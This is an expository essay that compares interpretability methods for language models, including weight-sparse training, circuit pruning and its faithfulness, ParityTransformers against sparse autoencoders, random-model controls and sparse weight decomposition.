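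For tiny models, an interpretability tool can take more compute to train than the model itself. Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). To study its MLP, they trained a transcoder, a sparse substitute that predicts the MLP's output from its input using a catalogue of features. The transformer was trained on about 98 million tokens and the transcoder on 1.64 billion activation samples. By the 6ND rule for estimating training compute, the transcoder took about 12 times as much as the transformer.

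Reconstruction error is the other drawback. In the GPT-4 example, it was equivalent to losing nine tenths of the training compute. Users never notice this error, but an auditor who reads only the features may miss what it contains. A ParityTransformer has no reconstruction error at its MLPs, although its attention steps still read the full vectors.

### The frontier for weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by how small a part of a network can do a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two next tokens in Python code. In one, it must choose whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

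For each task, an optimizer searches for a minimal circuit. Every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or write to one number in the residual stream) gets an on-off switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the pretraining text (mean ablation), so it no longer carries information about the input. The optimizer adjusts the switches to lower the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. It keeps the smallest circuit it can find with a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct token a probability of about 86 percent. The score is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, connecting the remaining nodes, averaged over the tasks.

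Plotting this score against pretraining loss gives a capability-interpretability frontier, the best loss available at each circuit size. Zeroing more weights in a network of fixed size moves it along the frontier, making its circuits smaller but its loss higher. Widening the network without adding nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss, which shifts the frontier.

But the plot doesn't show compute. A wider network uses more of it on current hardware, so some of the improvement comes from the extra compute. A developer deciding whether to use the method also needs to see the frontier at equal training compute.

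Training for longer didn't have the same benefit, because it lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. Training on more tokens is the usual way to reduce a loss gap, but it may also make the model somewhat less interpretable. Researchers should therefore measure loss and circuit size on the same checkpoint, not take the loss from a long run and the circuits from a short one.

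The same result is a reason to choose a dense baseline with the same loss, since a model that has learned less may look simpler. Requiring every circuit to reach the same task loss removes part of this bias, but a weak model may still look simpler because fewer other skills share the circuit's neurons. When Gao's group compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

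Counting edges favors the sparse model. In a dense network, every remaining neuron connects to every remaining channel it could read, so 20 neurons and 20 channels have 400 edges between them. In a sparse network, the same 40 nodes could have far fewer. Having fewer edges helps someone drawing the circuit, but a 16-fold reduction in edges could correspond to only a fourfold reduction in nodes, so it would be useful to report both.

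The dense model in this comparison also had no post-hoc tools. Gao's group pruned its raw neurons and channels, which interpretability researchers already expect to be hard to read. They cite earlier work in which circuits built from autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, but that work used other models and tasks. The factor of 16 is good evidence that sparse training changes how a network organizes its computation, but it doesn't show how much a sparse model improves on a dense model with a good transcoder.

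Understanding an interpretable model also takes human time. Gao's group spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple. The string-closing circuit was the easiest. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The components of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections, and the group doubts anyone could trace it without already knowing the task.

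### Whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit can be small and readable and still misdescribe the model. Gao's group checked for this by removing the circuit's nodes from the model and leaving everything else intact. Performance on the task dropped severely. This shows that the model needs those nodes for the task, but not that they do the same job in the full model as in the circuit.

They acknowledge that their circuits fall short of a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values from other inputs, and swaps any values the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, performance shouldn't change.

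Drori (2026) repeated the sparse-training experiment on simple English stories. According to Turner's group, the resulting circuits were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to the model's computation. The replication supported the main finding about size, though it counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

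A small circuit with a low task loss is weak evidence that the model contains that mechanism. Drori used the pruning method to look for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which no sensible model of English would do. The method found one with about 30 nodes and over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

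The circuits for real tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attends to the name when the model predicts the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends evenly to all the words, which works only because the remaining nodes respond to almost nothing but names. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the full model finds the name. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit.

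Drori then tested whether circuits generalize like the model they came from. The prompts named two people, and the correct pronoun matched the first person's gender. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender, which it couldn't have managed with that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that used only the shortcut and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

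One cause may be the normalization step before the output, which rescales the final vector to a standard size. Pruning removes most of what the network writes to that vector, so the step amplifies what remains. A few nodes can then have the effect that many nodes had together in the full model. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalize better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller, so it isn't a complete solution.

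These results apply to the pruning method more than to sparse training. Drori mostly used zero ablation, which sets deleted nodes to zero, because it gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. Mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it needed around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao's group used mean ablation, so their circuits may be better than Drori's.

At least one of them passed a demanding test. The bracket-counting circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken in a long list. Gao's group predicted that the full, unpruned model would therefore close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Such lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts a new mistake in the full model is much more convincing than one that only reproduces correct answers.

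The 16-fold difference might remain under a better pruning method, since the same flaws could shrink circuits in both kinds of model, but they may not shrink them equally. A repeat of the comparison should run nonsense tasks on both models, test the circuits on prompts that separate the intended rule from shortcuts, and switch off random subsets of the unused nodes. The last step makes it harder for the search to find a set of deletions whose errors happen to cancel.

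### Reading one weight at a time

Another test doesn't involve searching for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove a single weight and find the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short Python function. One rule is that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

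To score a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this undoes at least 75 percent of the damage to the loss, restoring the weight everywhere else undoes no more than 25 percent, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. Without the last condition, the rule "always" would pass. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a passing rule. In the last column, a weight counts only if its average score over ten new samples of text is reliably high.

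| Model | Same text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's weight-sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's weight-sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The ratio between sparse and dense models grows as the test gets stricter. Drori's sparse model has 1.6 times the dense model's rate on the text used to write the rules, and over six times on ten new samples. Quoted figures also depend on the test. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract for the same study, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which are the rates on one new sample. The full paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which matches none of the columns.

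The absolute rates aren't very meaningful, since they changed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and they rarely involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens. A weight with a more abstract role would fail the test even if a person could explain it easily.

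The comparison between sparse and dense models is informative but uneven. Drori's two models share an architecture, but the study didn't match them on loss. Individual weights in the dense models also tend to have very small effects, which makes any rule hard to verify. Few people try to understand a dense model by reading its raw weights, so a fairer comparison would be with the connections between features in a transcoder.

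### ParityTransformers against autoencoders

Mack and colleagues made the right comparison. They trained sparse autoencoders on their loss-matched dense baselines, then compared the resulting features with those of their interpretable architecture.

The first test used three behaviours that researchers had already traced in other models: choosing which of two named people a sentence should end with, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, and completing a range of years with a larger number. For each behaviour, an algorithm repeatedly made the single most useful feature edit until the model's answer changed to a chosen target. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits on all three. Its advantage was smallest on the task with two named people, which depends mostly on attention.

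They also steered the models toward chosen concepts during generation and had a language model grade the text. The ParityTransformer reached a peak concept score of about 0.23, against 0.18 for the dense model, and its writing deteriorated less as the steering got stronger. This may be because later bottlenecks discard any part of the intervention that doesn't fit their short lists of features.

The results on SAEBench, the benchmark suite for autoencoders, were mixed. On sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept from a few features, the ParityTransformer scored 0.802, while two kinds of autoencoder scored 0.786 and 0.769. The ParityTransformer also showed almost no feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature stays off in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature is on. For example, a feature for words beginning with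 S might stay off for "snake" if there is a separate snake feature, so anyone relying on the S feature would miss that word.

The ParityTransformer did worse on automated interpretability, scoring 0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891. In this test, a language model describes a feature from examples, and the score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. The ParityTransformer's features are apparently easier to use for changing the model but harder to describe. The ParityTransformer also did worse on some causal tests, but SAEBench advises against using these on models under 2 billion parameters because the results are too noisy.

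The results were closer on a practical task. Mack's group hid 100 documents containing a planted word pair among 12,800 clean ones, then searched for them by comparing the model's internal features on each document with its features on a prompt that triggered the planted behaviour. The small ParityTransformer's features did about as well as an autoencoder's, though precision was low for both. But the ParityTransformer has features at every layer, whereas the dense model needs a separately trained autoencoder wherever someone wants to search.

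This is moderate evidence that the ParityTransformer has an advantage over a dense model with autoencoders, mainly in control. Whether that justifies several times the training compute depends on how much a developer needs precise edits. A developer who mostly wants readable descriptions would do better with the dense model, according to these scores.

### Controls for interpretability scores

All of these scores need their own baseline, because some are high even when there is little to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the scores for automated interpretability and reconstruction were similar to those for trained models. This may be because a random network still passes on information about the current word, and a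 feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

Korznikov and colleagues used a different control, keeping the trained language models but restricting the autoencoders. In one version, the directions that features write to stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In a third, the weights that determine when a feature turns on stayed random. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing.

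The results show that a high score isn't proof that an autoencoder has found the model's real features, but they don't show that learning is unnecessary. The restricted autoencoders weren't entirely random, since each could still train its other parts. With a similarity limit of 0.8, a direction that starts out perpendicular to a useful feature can also turn until its similarity to that feature is 0.6.

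An experiment with artificial data supports this. Korznikov's group built vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent. Rare features are often the ones a safety auditor cares about, and an autoencoder can miss them even when its average reconstruction is good.

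This matters for the ParityTransformer because its catalogue also consists of fixed, untrained directions. It beat the better autoencoder by 0.016 on sparse probing, which is less than the 0.03 gap between trained and restricted autoencoders in the other study. A useful control would be to train an autoencoder on the dense baseline with the ParityTransformer's fixed catalogue. If that autoencoder scored as well as the ParityTransformer, training the whole model around the bottleneck would have added nothing to the sparse probing score.

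Mack's group argue that their design avoids the problem because the MLPs can only use the listed features. That guarantees that the features matter to the computation, but not that a person can understand them, and an untrained ParityTransformer would have the same guarantee. Researchers should run each metric on an untrained copy of each architecture and report how much better the trained model scores.

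### Scores that a dense model cannot have

Some interpretability metrics apply only to a model's own concept module. For example, a developer could report what share of each prediction in Steerling-8B comes from labelled concepts. A dense baseline has no such module and therefore no score, so we can't use the share to tell whether the module made anything easier to understand. A developer could also raise the share by choosing to penalize the unlabelled parts, even if the labelled concepts began to carry information that doesn't match their names.

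The fix is to measure something both models can do. If the module detects legal language, a researcher can train a simple classifier on the dense model's activations, using the same labels, and compare the classifier with the module on new text. If the module is meant to help people edit the model, the researcher can pursue the same editing goal in both models and compare success and side effects. The dense model's tools may need extra training, and that compute counts toward the dense model's total.

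### Finding sparse structure in dense models

If researchers could extract a sparse, readable network from an ordinary model, there would be less reason to train an interpretable one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from some inputs and writes to some outputs. An algorithm chooses the nonzero entries so that the matrix's output on sample text stays as close as possible to the original. Researchers can then rank the units by their effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked ones and switch off the rest, as they would with features.

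The method needs very little data. For one matrix in GPT-2, 16,384 tokens were enough to keep the increase in loss below 0.001 nats, while transcoders needed about 2 million for a similar result. For one matrix in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the method used 2,048 tokens, while the transcoders used 67 to 134 million. At about the same loss, its circuits also had fewer edges than those built from transcoder features.

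Edge counts again favour the sparser design. In the GPT-2 matrix, a unit has about 1,500 connections on average, compared with 3,840 for a transcoder feature whose weights are all nonzero. Yan's group also report using fewer units, which is better evidence than the edge counts. But a neuron in a weight-sparse model has only a few dozen connections. The units also aren't selective the way features are, since nothing forces most of them to be inactive on a given token.

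Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 was harder, because the errors accumulated and the loss rose to 3.90. Retraining the nonzero values brought it down to 3.44. A sparse model with about the same number of nonzero weights, which the group trained from scratch, reached 3.45. The decomposition used 21 million tokens and the sparse model used 2.9 billion, but the 21 million doesn't include the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

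The sparse model used for comparison was also weak. Only about 68 percent of its weights were zero, compared with 99.9 percent in the sparsest models of Gao's group, and Yan's group evaluated it a little over halfway through its planned training. On two of four tasks, removing its supposed circuit barely affected performance. But the search could select only MLP channels, and one of those two tasks, the one with two named people, relies heavily on attention. The experiment shows that decomposition is a serious alternative at moderate sparsity, but it doesn't yet compete with the very sparse models whose circuits people can draw.

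The work by Turner's group suggests why that may be difficult. A dense model packs more features into its residual stream than the stream has dimensions, so unrelated features end up connected. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model in general instead of one prompt at a time. In the tiny transformer, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, and other parts of the model counteract the connection.

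To find such connections, Turner's group wrote out the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other part of the model. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million "virtual" weights. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07.

The remaining 15 percent is still about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original network has. When they cut the virtual weights to roughly the original number, performance got much worse. They conclude that the model is "still dense in this basis" and suspect that choosing better features would help more than ranking weights better. For now, this favours training for sparsity over looking for it afterwards, though the evidence comes from only one tiny model.

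Gao's group also tried combining the two approaches by training a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. One readable channel in the sparse model recorded whether a string had opened with a single or double quote. Changing that channel made the dense model much more likely to close the string with the other kind. An edit on a different task had a weaker effect. If this works at scale, developers could use the sparse model to study the dense one. They would still need the compute to train the sparse model, but users would keep the dense model and lose no capability. Gao's group suggest limiting the compute by training the sparse model only on text related to a particular concern, such as deception.
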